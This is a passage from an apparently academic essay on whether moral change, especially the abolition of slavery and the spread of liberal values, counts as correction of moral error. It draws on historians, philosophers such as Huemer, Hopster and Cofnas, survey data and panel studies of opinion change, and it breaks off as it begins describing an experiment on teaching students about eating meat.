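Slaves resisted for thousands of years before anyone formed a society to abolish slavery, so their resistance doesn't explain why British campaigners did so in 1787. Christopher Brown, who wrote *Moral Capital* (2006), thinks politics explains it. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for the antislavery movement but did not cause it. Before the war, nearly everyone in the empire except the slaves gained from keeping quiet about slavery. Then American patriots blamed British slave merchants, the British blamed American planters, and each side found the subject useful. After the war, different groups found that opposing the slave trade served other causes they cared about. Quakers had first given up owning slaves partly to show what it meant to be a Quaker. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown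 considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his early twenties and wanted to make a name for himself.

Brown doesn't think these motives made the campaigners insincere, or that the campaigners had to discover that slavery was wrong. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing, much as people today may think factory farming is cruel but keep buying meat. Brown sees a wide gap between holding a view and acting on it, and in his account the campaign mostly helped people cross it.

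Anderson's lecture "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress" (2014) begins with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". Anderson says he felt no scruples about the trade until abolitionists challenged it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began, and that there is little evidence that self-interest blinded the wider British public. Even the trade's defenders in Britain mostly avoided saying that slavery was just, and argued instead that the country needed the money.

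Tam also denies that the campaign was the kind of inquiry Anderson recommends, in which the oppressed confront the powerful directly and as equals. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, former slaves living in London, published books against slavery and helped found a group called the Sons of Africa, but most of the campaigners and petitioners were white Britons. Brown says that nobody among the abolitionists really asked the slaves what they wanted. Tam thinks the campaigners won because they persuaded Britons that the trade, which they had gone along with as something "we" do, disgraced the nation.

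If Brown and Tam are right, the British campaign did more to make people act on their belief that the slave trade was wrong than to change that belief. This reading is probably too generous to the public. Someone who calls the slave trade evil but wouldn't pay a penny more for sugar to end it doesn't seem to give the evil much weight, and giving it too little weight is also a value error. Some of the families who gave up sugar in the 1790s had begun to weigh it differently. But people can change these weights out of national pride, which they can also take in bad things, as easily as by learning something.

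### What the petitions show

The campaign against slavery grew during the Industrial Revolution, and Figueroa and Fouka (2023) offer an economic explanation in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*. They argue that industry gave money and influence to people who already held values opposed to slavery and had little to lose from ending it.

Economists collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, and compared 9,134 parishes. Richer or better-educated places might have both industrialised and petitioned more, so the economists needed measures of industrialisation that didn't depend on factors like these. One measure combined the coal under a parish with the growth of coal use across England. The other combined the presence of a water mill in the fifteenth century with the growth of industrial output, since places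 that used water power early tended to industrialise early. Both measures change over time, so the economists could follow each parish as industry grew and control for permanent differences between parishes. On both measures, parishes petitioned more as they industrialised. The result also held when the economists used the flow and slope of rivers to predict where mills would stand.

An antislavery petition from Manchester in 1806 still has its signatures, and family historians have matched some of the names to trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group among them and signed earlier than merchants or lawyers. Among the prominent men of the period, manufacturers were more likely than other social and economic groups to join the antislavery society, and they gave it more money. Only being a Quaker predicted membership more strongly.

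When Parliament debated emancipation in 1833, members with industrial interests voted for lower compensation to slave owners and better conditions for the apprentices. Among members with merchant interests, 30% had links to slave ownership, compared with 15% of the landed gentry and 7% of members with noble titles. Only one manufacturer had such links. If interests alone had shaped members' views, the nobility would have been more hostile to slavery than the merchants, but the economists did not find that.

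The economists think values explain the difference. In the speeches of 1832 and 1833, industrialists used more words about harm and fairness than other members did, even when they were not discussing slavery, and nobles used fewer. Counting words is a crude way to measure values, particularly since the economists used a dictionary based on modern English. But industrialists are unlikely to have changed how they talked about everything else to win a debate about slavery. The economists also found little sign that industrialists voted as they did because they wanted free trade or were courting antislavery voters.

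On this account, Britain's values could change a great deal without many individuals changing theirs. People with one set of values gained influence and people with other values lost it, as happens when a new generation replaces an old one. This process doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake. If factory owners had grown rich on slave plantations, it might have made slavery more secure, as the growth of cotton did in the American South.

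The history of abolition can also be read as support for pluralism. People whose income doesn't depend on a practice may find it easier to see what is wrong with it, as Anderson's theory of bias predicts. Manufacturers who opposed slavery were much slower to see what was wrong with their own mills. In 1830 the reformer Richard Oastler wrote to a Leeds newspaper about "Yorkshire slavery", complaining that campaigners against colonial slavery ignored the children working thirteen hours a day in Bradford. Many of the landowners who attacked the factories had less to say about the plantations. If no single group rules, each may expose the wrongs that others profit from, provided that it has some reason to care about the victims.

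### Whether it could have gone otherwise

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, used abolition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that the values of the distant future may depend on what people do now. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation linked to that movement, many readers found this the most provocative part of the book. He argued that abolition was not inevitable and that campaigners, writers and rebel slaves brought it about. In remarks that appear in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he said more cautiously that abolition was "at least arguably" largely contingent.

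Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* describes a long debate among historians about why Britain abolished slavery. In 1944 Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. In the 1970s historians showed that the slave economy had remained profitable well into the nineteenth century. Later studies of plantation records, described on the website History in Focus, portray the planters as efficient managers who were keen to try new machines and crops. Slavery was therefore not in economic decline when abolitionists attacked it. Wyman-McCarthy thinks almost all scholars now accept that mass opposition to slavery wasn't inevitable, but that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after the American War of Independence, while MacAskill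 stresses the choices activists made in those circumstances.

Brown goes further than most in saying that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and, too strongly, that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or power. Saint-Domingue's slaves had forced the French to free them by 1793, while Britain was still the leading slave-trading nation, and Pennsylvania had passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780. But Britain did use its navy and diplomats to end the slave trade of weaker countries. Their governments gave in because Britain was stronger, and the experience did not teach them that the trade was wrong.

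Abolition may have depended on chance and still have been the discovery of a moral truth, because discoveries in physics depend on chance too. Clouds nearly ruined the eclipse observations on Príncipe in 1919. If both of that year's expeditions had failed, astronomers would have had to wait only until 1922, when an expedition to Australia confirmed Einstein's prediction at another eclipse. Bad luck could have delayed the discovery, but what astronomers found depended on how light bends. If abolition tracks a moral truth, we should expect other societies to have reached it eventually, even without Clarkson or the American war.

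It is hard to find out whether free people in different societies would have come to oppose slavery independently. Members of the antislavery movements in Pennsylvania, Britain and France read each other's books, so these movements were not independent discoveries. Slaves nearly everywhere tried to escape, which is independent evidence that people disliked being enslaved without needing a philosophy to tell them why. But it doesn't show that free people would have come to agree with them. Roman slaves rebelled, and Rome kept slavery for centuries afterwards.

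### Going back

Some societies abolished slavery and then brought it back. The trustees who founded the colony of Georgia banned it in 1735, mainly because they wanted a colony of small farmers who could defend the border with Spanish Florida. Settlers complained that they couldn't compete with South Carolina, and the ban ended in 1751. By the usual measures of a successful experiment, the result favored slavery, because Georgia's white settlers had tried both arrangements and preferred it, but nobody asked the people they bought.

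France reversed abolition on a much larger scale. In 1802 Napoleon's government made peace with Britain, which reopened the Atlantic to French ships. It decided to keep slavery in the colonies it was getting back, including Martinique, where British occupation had prevented abolition from taking effect. It also sent an army to Guadeloupe, where people had been free for eight years. Some had served as soldiers of the republic, and several hundred blew themselves up with their leader, Louis Delgrès, rather than surrender. The army won, and France restored slavery in Guadeloupe, where it lasted until 1848.

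The outcome was different in Saint-Domingue. French troops had already captured Toussaint, and many of his officers had changed sides. But when news came from Guadeloupe, people understood that the French intended to re-enslave them, and the revolt spread until the French army had to leave. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, though nobody in Paris had learned in the meantime that slavery was acceptable. Military need and money explain much of both decisions, since France needed black soldiers during the war and wanted sugar once it was over. Whether the people of an island stayed free depended on who won the fighting there, so if abolition was a correction, armies could undo it.

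Whenever abolition was reversed, rulers or slave owners wanted the reversal. There is no known case in which freed people as a group campaigned to become slaves again. This is the strongest point in favour of treating abolition as more than drift, since drift should have moved people in both directions.

### Facts, voices and values

The factual mistakes were the easiest to correct. British merchants claimed that the slave trade was a nursery for the navy's sailors, and Clarkson used the crew lists of slave ships to show that more than a fifth of their sailors died. About 180,000 black men served in the Union army during the American Civil War, which made it hard to keep claiming that they couldn't fight. As with the beliefs about light, there was a standard for judging these beliefs and a signal when they were wrong. The response was often slow, because people who profited from a false belief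 found ways to keep it.

People were less willing to listen to former slaves. Tam notes that white abolitionists often described slavery as cruelty and thought the remedy was sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them, saying that they wanted dignity and full political and legal rights. This is the best example of one group correcting the values of another, because the white abolitionists already believed in human dignity and had failed to see what it required. But this was possible only because they were willing to be corrected by a former slave, and most white people of the time were not.

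Some people knew the facts, heard the complaints and still believed in slavery. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued in the 1850s that most labourers, white as well as black, would be better off with masters. He could have accepted that slaves ran away without changing his view, since children run away from their parents too. The Civil War ended slavery, but it didn't prove to people like him that they were wrong, and many former slaveholders still believed in white supremacy. Southern legislatures soon passed laws that punished black people for leaving an employer or having no job. The amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 made an exception for people convicted of crimes, and Southern states used it to hire out prisoners, most of them black, to mines and plantations.

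Their descendants mostly think that slavery was wrong. Some were persuaded by arguments, but many simply grew up in a country where it was illegal and where black people could increasingly speak for themselves. Whether this completed the correction depends on the standard. If a rule must be one that everyone subject to it could accept, as Anderson thinks, then slavery failed the standard, the slaves' resistance was evidence of this, and the laws that followed preserved at least part of the gain. Railton's standard, which counts everyone's interests equally, gives the same result. But if Fitzhugh's values could have survived every improvement that he would have recognised as one, a constructivist such as Street would have to say that he was never mistaken about them, whatever his descendants came to think.

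### Generalising from one history

Anderson claims that contention by the oppressed is needed to correct the moral judgement of the powerful, and most of her evidence comes from abolition. This one case is enough to refute the idea that better arguments always prevail in a reasonable time, but it can't show that contention is always necessary. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and limited the working hours of children in textile mills in 1833, although cattle couldn't campaign for themselves and the children had little power to resist. If mass resistance by the victims were the only way to correct a moral mistake, nobody could correct one about animals or future generations.

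We also can't separate the causes of abolition by studying abolition alone, because arguments, revolts, wars and new industries came in the same decades, and we can't observe the 1780s without the American Revolution. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a short essay on Anderson's lecture, notes that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive, and that they can fail. To find out whether contention tends to improve people's values, we would need to compare many movements, including the ones we now think were wrong. We would also need to decide which movements were wrong without relying on who won.

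For comparison, Tsar Alexander II freed more than twenty million Russian serfs by decree in 1861, two years before Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, without an election, a free press or a mass movement. Five years earlier he had warned the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. So he feared contention, even though he allowed little of it. The serfs had no say in the terms, and most had to pay for their land in instalments that the government cancelled only after the revolution of 1905.

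## The spread of liberal values as evidence of moral truth

Russia ended serfdom and the United States ended slavery within five years of each other, though their governments had little in common. Michael Huemer thinks history is full of such coincidences. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies across the world have become more liberal on one issue after another, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people have slowly been finding this out.

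He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless coercion and violence, not the programme of any party. He says that nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, but that most people in history were not.

### The trends

Huemer's evidence covers many practices:

| Practice | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
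| Killing in general | 10–30% of all deaths in prehistoric and tribal societies | A far smaller share in twentieth-century Europe and the United States |
| Homicide in Europe | About 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 | About 3 |
| Torture | An accepted way to investigate crimes such as witchcraft | Illegal in Europe and most other places |
| Slavery | Legal in many societies, and defended by Aristotle | Illegal in every country |
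| Women's suffrage | Rare until about 1920 | Normal wherever there are elections |
| Democracy | No country in 1800, by modern standards | About half of all countries |

Huemer thinks attitudes changed along with the practices. In 1804 Aaron Burr, then vice president of the United States, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable for a respected politician now. Conquerors such as Alexander and Peter earned the title "the Great", whereas today people would be more likely to call them criminals. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved in the other direction.

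Some of these figures are weaker evidence about values than they seem. Homicide can fall because police catch more killers and surgeons save more of the wounded, even if people are as quick to anger as before. The estimates for prehistoric killing come from sixteen archaeological sites, and archaeologists disagree about how typical such sites are. Many governments that have banned torture still use it. The decline of slavery is better evidence, because people once defended slavery openly and now hardly anyone does.

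### How Huemer thinks the truth spreads

Huemer thinks people have a general capacity for knowing things without observation, which they use in mathematics and can also use in ethics. He accepts that emotions, genes and upbringing distort most moral beliefs. But some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice a mistake that others miss, though their own views seldom differ much from the common opinions of their time. John Locke argued in 1689 that rulers should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought oaths could not bind them. Once most people had accepted Locke's position, reformers could ask why atheists should be an exception.

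Huemer expects such reformers to prevail because they argue better and because reflective people tend to become writers, professors or leaders. The history of slavery makes this doubtful, since many of its defenders were also highly educated and had far more power than the abolitionists.

He also has to answer Harman's complaint that moral facts don't explain anything we observe. He agrees that injustice has no physical effects, but thinks we can explain an event by showing that it was to be expected:

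1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to believe that it is seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish what they believe to be seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 1. The main evidence for that step is that moral beliefs have become more liberal, which makes them more accurate only if liberalism is true. Huemer can reply that scientists also assume a hypothesis to see how well it explains the evidence. That is fair, but then his argument is only as good as his case against the rival explanations.

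### Hopster's answers to three challenges

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, divides Huemer's case against the rivals into three challenges for anti-realists. One, the scope challenge, is that anti-realists often explain moral beliefs by natural selection, which is far too slow to explain why white Americans' views on segregation changed so much after the 1960s. Hopster agrees that selection is too slow, but replies that few anti-realists think otherwise. Street, for instance, held that culture and argument also help form our considered judgements.

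The coincidence challenge is harder to meet. Slavery may have ended because it no longer suited industrial economies, but that would not by itself explain why women got the vote, torture lost favour and war came to seem less glorious at about the same time. Huemer thinks that explaining each change separately would leave an enormous coincidence, since all the changes express equal respect for persons.

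Hopster replies that the changes were not independent. Campaigners for racial equality and for women's rights borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and the American Revolution encouraged the French one. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations in 1948, after a war that had shocked them all, rather than each discovering its principles on their own. Agreement among countries that learn their values from each other is therefore not independent evidence for those values, just as fifty newspapers printing the same agency report do not independently confirm it.

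Many societies also became richer, healthier, better educated and more industrial. Hopster thinks similar conditions produce similar problems, which people often solve in similar ways. For example, merchants who trade with strangers from many nations need rules that everyone can accept.

This is a better explanation of why countries changed together than of why they moved towards equality. In the nineteenth century, ships and telegraphs also spread theories of racial superiority, and South Africa built an industrial economy while denying most of its people the vote. Hopster would add that the defeat of Nazi Germany discredited racism and that the later collapse of the Soviet Union helped liberal values to spread. These are good historical explanations, but they imply that the direction of change depended partly on who won.

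Hopster calls the remaining problem the inference challenge. Suppose people believe they should respect members of their own tribe, then realise that members and outsiders don't differ in any relevant way, and conclude that they should respect outsiders too. Huemer asks where the realisation came from, if not from an intuition of moral truth. Hopster thinks it can come from comparing cases. Someone appalled by dog fighting who eats meat from factory farms may feel pressed to say what the difference is, and if he can't find one, he will probably change his mind about one of them.

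As Hopster admits, people who want to be consistent can also become less inclusive. So the desire for consistency explains why reformers argued as they did, but not why they succeeded. He attributes their success to social conditions. Philosophers had criticised slavery long before the campaign against it, and he cites Nigel Pleasants, who argues that the campaign could succeed only once wage labour offered a practical alternative. Hopster objects that "slavery is unjust" doesn't explain why abolition came when it did.

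He concludes that anti-realists explain the history better. I think he is right as a reply to Huemer's intuitions. But he also says that historical experience taught people which norms lead to flourishing and which to suffering. Railton, who thinks moral facts are facts about people's interests, could say that in learning this, people discovered moral facts.

### Self-interest and sympathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, questions an assumption shared by Huemer and many of his opponents that societies' values would diverge if there were no moral truths. Cofnas thinks most people everywhere dislike being bullied, and that this alone would push societies in a liberal direction whenever ordinary people had enough power.

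According to the anthropological studies he cites, nomadic hunter-gatherers share the meat of large animals with the whole group and do not let one man give orders to another. He infers that our ancestors overthrew their dominant males long before farming began. Farming led to larger populations, which needed leaders, and to armies, which made those leaders hard to remove. Hierarchical states then destroyed or absorbed their more equal neighbours. Their subjects still disliked being abused and pushed back when they could, so the modern trend is partly a return to older norms.

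If this account is right, the liberal trend Huemer describes is only the recent part of a longer history. For thousands of years before it, societies converged on kings, priests and armies. A philosopher in ancient Egypt could have used Huemer's reasoning to argue that the best explanation was that hierarchy is objectively right. Huemer would answer that conquest explains that convergence much better. No doubt it does, but armies also helped to spread liberal institutions, for example in Germany and Japan after 1945.

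Foragers usually extended equality only to members of their own group. In twentieth-century studies of small societies, war accounted for between 8.3% and 59% of men's deaths. People can want fair treatment for themselves without caring about anyone else, so Cofnas needs more than self-interest to explain why modern societies extend equality to so many people. He suggests that people come to sympathise with those they live among, that one group's success encourages others to demand the same, and that people who live in safety become more sensitive to violence. The American colonists demanded liberty for themselves but kept their slaves. Cofnas asks why, if they had recognised a moral truth, they applied it only where it suited them. Huemer can reply that, like Locke, they saw only part of the truth.

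Sympathy with foreigners remains weak. Cofnas reports that the United States spent less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and that in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought this was too much and only 6% thought it was too little. He argues that both realists and anti-realists can expect societies to become more liberal, so the trend doesn't favour either view. He doesn't claim to have refuted realism.

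In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) accepts most of this story but thinks it supports another kind of realism. If moral truths are about what people have reason to do for their own long-term ends, then people who pursue their interests and gradually settle on fairer rules are discovering moral truths. David Gauthier, for example, argued that rational people competing for scarce goods would accept fair limits on their behaviour, because everyone does better when all keep to them. Arvan adds that prudent people, not knowing their own futures, avoid wronging others because wrongdoing so often ends badly for the wrongdoer. These theories specify the steps by which people should become more liberal, so historians can test them.

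Arvan concedes that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit from injustice all their lives. He replies that unjust systems tend to break down over generations, but that would not have affected the interests of a Jamaican planter who died rich and respected in 1780, unless he cared about his descendants. If the planter's interests are the standard, he may have made no moral mistake. Confirming the predictions would also not show that morality is a matter of self-interest. An error theorist could use Gauthier's theory to predict how people will bargain and still deny that any bargain is morally right. Arvan's view therefore has to depend mostly on his separate arguments for treating prudence as the basis of morality.

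### What would favour one side

Looking at how liberal values fare in hard times would help show whether they are moral discoveries. Doctors did not stop believing in germs during the Great Depression, and if liberal values are similar discoveries, they should also survive poverty and fear fairly well. If they depend on comfort and safety, they should weaken when people lose these. A moral realist can blame some weakening on bias, but if he does so every time, he can no longer claim that history supports his view.

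Self-interest would also be a less plausible explanation for the spread of liberal values if people often changed their minds against their own interests, as the well-born do when they come to favour opening posts to people of lower birth. Growing concern for animals is one example, but sympathy may explain it without moral facts, and most people who express this concern still eat meat from factory farms.

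Independent discovery would be better evidence still. In the fifth century BCE, the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued that people should care about everyone impartially and condemned wars of conquest, so these ideas did not start with modern Europe. But they did not prevail in China, and Mozi may have reached them by trying to be consistent, as Hopster would expect. Hardly any society is now isolated enough to provide a new test.

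### What surveys of values show

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes the survey's best-known result. As societies industrialise and then come to depend more on knowledge than on factories, people tend to put less weight on tradition and survival and more on self-expression. This seems to fit Huemer's account.

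But a country can become more liberal while the gap between it and others widens. In a 2024 study of 406,185 people in 76 countries, researchers measured how widely countries' average answers to 40 questions were spread in each period between 1981 and 2022. The spread grew on 27 of the questions. It grew most on those about personal freedom and obedience, by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children.

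Australia and Pakistan, for example, have diverged on obedience. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named it as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Differences between countries also grew among those that took part at least three, four or five times, so the growth was not only due to different countries joining the survey. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike.

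Huemer could answer that forty years is a short time. If two countries start with 10% of people accepting homosexuality, and one reaches 70% before the other begins to change, the gap will grow to 60 points but may close later. The spread did grow more slowly after the first five periods. But on the questions where countries diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. So his claim that liberalisation affects virtually every country isn't true of these values over this period. It may still be true of slavery, which those questions didn't cover.

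The results also count against explaining liberal values by wealth alone. Hong Kong and Canada grew richer by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, but faster in Canada. Teaching children to work hard became less important to people in Canada and more important to people in Hong Kong. Of the explanations discussed so far, Hopster's emphasis on mutual influence fits these results best, since neighbours usually influence each other most.

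More recent figures look less like a steady trend. Gallup found in 2025 that 68% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage, but that support among Republicans had fallen from 55% in 2022 to 41%. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe, but V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates governments, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024. This was the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. The two world wars were much worse setbacks, and liberal values recovered from them. But the trend could not be evidence for much if no setback could count against it.

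### Judging the past by the present

Even a perfectly steady trend is progress only if it leads towards something good. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the problem that we learned our values from the same history we are judging, so that history will look like movement towards them. The inductive argument for moral catastrophes faced the same difficulty. The official's colleague, who thinks people should honour their ancestors by keeping their place, would see Huemer's table as a record of growing disrespect.

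This objection explains why we approve of where history has led, but not why so many countries moved in the same direction. For that, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer three explanations that don't involve moral truth:

- Liberalism may have spread in one great wave that could easily have been a different one, for instance if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War.
- Liberal societies may simply do better economically under present conditions.
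- Countries that trade with each other may conform to avoid conflict.

Each of these would explain past changes without giving us any reason to expect further improvement once conditions change.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think we overlook the ways in which the world has become worse, because people notice what their society has put right and risk disapproval if they defend values it has abandoned. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. The United States imprisons far more people than it used to. They also argue that smaller families may be a loss, on the utilitarian view that it is good to create happy lives. If American women had kept having at least four children each, more than a billion people might now be enjoying life there. Many readers will find it strange to call this moral decline, which is part of MacAskill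 and Moorhouse's point about what we overlook.

Huemer could say that factory farming shows that people's practices have become worse, but not their beliefs, because most people know little about it and dislike what they do know. This is partly true, but he counts changes in practice as evidence of better beliefs in his table, so he can't ignore practices that get worse.

Railton's mechanism depended on people who could protest, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that much past improvement did too. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't protest. Future engineers might also design digital minds that enjoy serving and never complain, and doing so might still be wrong. The 1822 law against cruelty to cattle shows that those who can't protest can still gain protection, but the success of people who could protest is weak evidence that others will fare as well.

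### Why a wider circle is a poor measure

Peter Singer and others describe progress as an expanding circle of concern that spreads from the family to the tribe, the nation, humanity and perhaps animals. Moral change can then be measured simply by counting who is included. Ruiz (2026), in *My first paper is out!*, a summary of his article on the subject, thinks this measure is too coarse because it captures the circle's width but not its depth, meaning how much each member counts. Singer gives equal weight to similar interests wherever they occur, which Ruiz pictures as a cylinder. Most people's concern is more like a cone, which can include exactly the same beings but gives strangers and animals much less weight than family.

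The difference between widening the moral circle and giving more weight to those inside it matters for judging Huemer's trends. Men rarely treated women as if they counted for nothing, so giving women the vote increased the weight of their interests rather than widening the circle. The voters who thought foreign aid was too high may also have included foreigners in their circle but given them very little weight. People have sometimes given others negative weight, as when they thought it positively good to kill enemy soldiers. A society could therefore widen its circle every century and still treat most of those inside it badly.

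Ruiz also thinks the measure is too narrow, because people can improve without including anyone new. They may develop better concepts, reform their institutions, prepare for harms that haven't happened yet or stop moralising about things that harm nobody. If we stretch the idea of a widening circle to cover all these changes, Ruiz says, it becomes another name for moral progress and no longer shows what the changes have in common. A historian then has to decide separately whether each change is an improvement. Some changes have also removed claims that people once took seriously. People in many societies thought the living owed the dead regular offerings, and a believer in those duties would say the circle has shrunk.

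### Who can say there has been progress

People with almost any view of morality can call the abolition of slavery moral progress, but they mean different things by it. Realists mean that people came closer to the moral truth, while idealised subjectivists and constructivists mean that people came closer to what their own values required. Expressivists are expressing approval of the change, and Kitcher means that a problem was solved well. Relativists can call abolition progress by their own society's code, but a society that brought slavery back could also call that progress by its own code.

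Only error theorists have to deny that abolition was an improvement. Someone who is more certain that it was an improvement than of any philosophical argument has a reason to reject error theory. But this doesn't help them choose between the other views, since all of them are compatible with that belief.

Moral progress also creates a problem for realists, since each mistake that people have corrected strengthens the inductive argument that we are making others. Huemer accepts that our society may have much left to learn, but he thinks we can trust its beliefs about slavery as we trust its beliefs about the age of the Earth. He knows that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old without knowing how scientists worked it out, because he trusts his society's scientific methods. But other people can check those methods. Scientists have dated meteorites by the decay of several different radioactive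 elements and got nearly the same age each time. Nobody has found a comparable way to check the reformers' intuitions. Many people came to agree with them, but Hopster and Cofnas can explain much of that agreement without supposing that the reformers were right.

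## How individuals change their moral views

On Huemer's account, moral progress depends on ordinary people recognising good moral arguments when they hear them. The error-correction argument similarly depends on free discussion changing some people's minds about their values. Sociologists have surveyed the same people's moral views several times over a few years, and psychologists have tried to change people's views in experiments.

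### New minds or new people

In 1972 more than 40% of American adults favoured a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. People may have changed their minds, or older people may have died and been replaced by younger people who disagreed with them. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tried to find out which process is more common. They analysed answers to 183 of the survey's items about politics, race, sex, religion and social life. The answers came from three groups of adults interviewed between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years.

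Suppose a woman says in 2008 that abortion should be illegal after a rape, and in 2010 that it should be legal. If she has changed her mind, her latest answer is the best guide to what she will say in 2012. If she has a settled view and one of her answers was a slip or a passing mood, the two answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

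third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight given to the second answer. If φ is 0.5, people's views are settled, and the closer φ is to 1, the more the changes in their views last. For most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 items, including many on abortion, race and gender, there was no evidence of lasting change.

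On abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about half, or 129 people, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. Because 147 did, Kiley and Vaisey concluded that about 18 people had really changed their minds. This is probably too low, because the 129 already includes some people who really changed their minds. If 37 people had changed their minds and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. Those 37 people are less than 2% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey estimated that fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most items, and no more than 5% on any. The same adjustment would double these estimates, but they would still be small.

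Small rates can add up, however. If 2% of adults made a lasting change every two years, about four in ten would have made one within fifty years, though not all in the same direction. The method also misses shifts that move everyone equally, and it can't distinguish a careless answer from a brief change of view. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six surveys that followed people for much longer to challenge the idea that lasting change is rare after youth. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that most sociologists who study the question have reached conclusions similar to Kiley and Vaisey's.

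Gay rights were an exception. All six items showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey attribute to the attention the issue received and to politicians changing their positions at the time. Opinion on marijuana also shifted a great deal in those years, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones.

Moral change could still be correction even if most of it comes through new generations. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Young physicists could check the eclipse photographs for themselves, but it is much less clear what young people check when they come to a different moral view from their grandparents. They may have weighed the arguments or just picked up the view from their friends.

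### Which arguments gain ground

The Swedish researcher Pontus Strimling and his colleagues think that arguments do matter, and that some kinds have an advantage. They note that liberals mostly judge moral questions by harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about authority, loyalty and purity. Arguments from harm and fairness can therefore persuade people in both groups, but the other kinds persuade mainly conservatives. So they expect positions supported by arguments from harm and fairness to gain support in both groups.

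A 2019 study tested whether moral positions gain support when they have stronger arguments from harm and fairness. It used 44 years of American polls on moral questions, covering 74 issues according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Positions with the stronger arguments tended to become more popular, among conservatives as well as liberals, and the greater their advantage, the faster their support grew. Support for same-sex marriage rose quickly because the case for it appeals to fairness, whereas the case against it appeals to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

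A simplified version of the model shows how a small advantage adds up. Suppose that every year 10% of a measure's opponents hear an argument that wins them over, while 6% of its supporters become opponents. Support that starts at 20% reaches about 55% in ten years and levels off at 62.5%. With the much lower rates that Kiley and Vaisey's findings suggest, say 1% and 0.6% a year, support would reach only about 26% after ten years. Arguments may therefore have most of their effect on young people whose views have not yet settled, or during the few years when an issue is widely discussed.

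In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while the more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative, as Strimling explains in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*. Evidence from everyday political discussion fits this pattern less well. In two American surveys, with 4,395 and 17,653 respondents, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the liberal opinion, but found little association among conservatives. This may be because conservatives mostly talk to each other. The surveys also compared different people, so they can't show that discussion changed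 anyone's mind.

If Strimling is right, people do respond to moral arguments, and public debate pushes opinion in a predictable direction. But that direction depends on which arguments people find persuasive. The official's colleague, who honours his ancestors, argues from authority and loyalty, so he would tend to lose support in an open debate whether or not he was right. A realist may answer that considerations that persuade everyone are more trustworthy than those that persuade only some. But Street would say that everyone may share them because everyone inherited them.

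### A lesson on eating meat

Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they report eating it about as often. Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped discover this, therefore expected a class on the subject not to change what students ate. Two other philosophers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, expected it would, and the three ran an experiment together.

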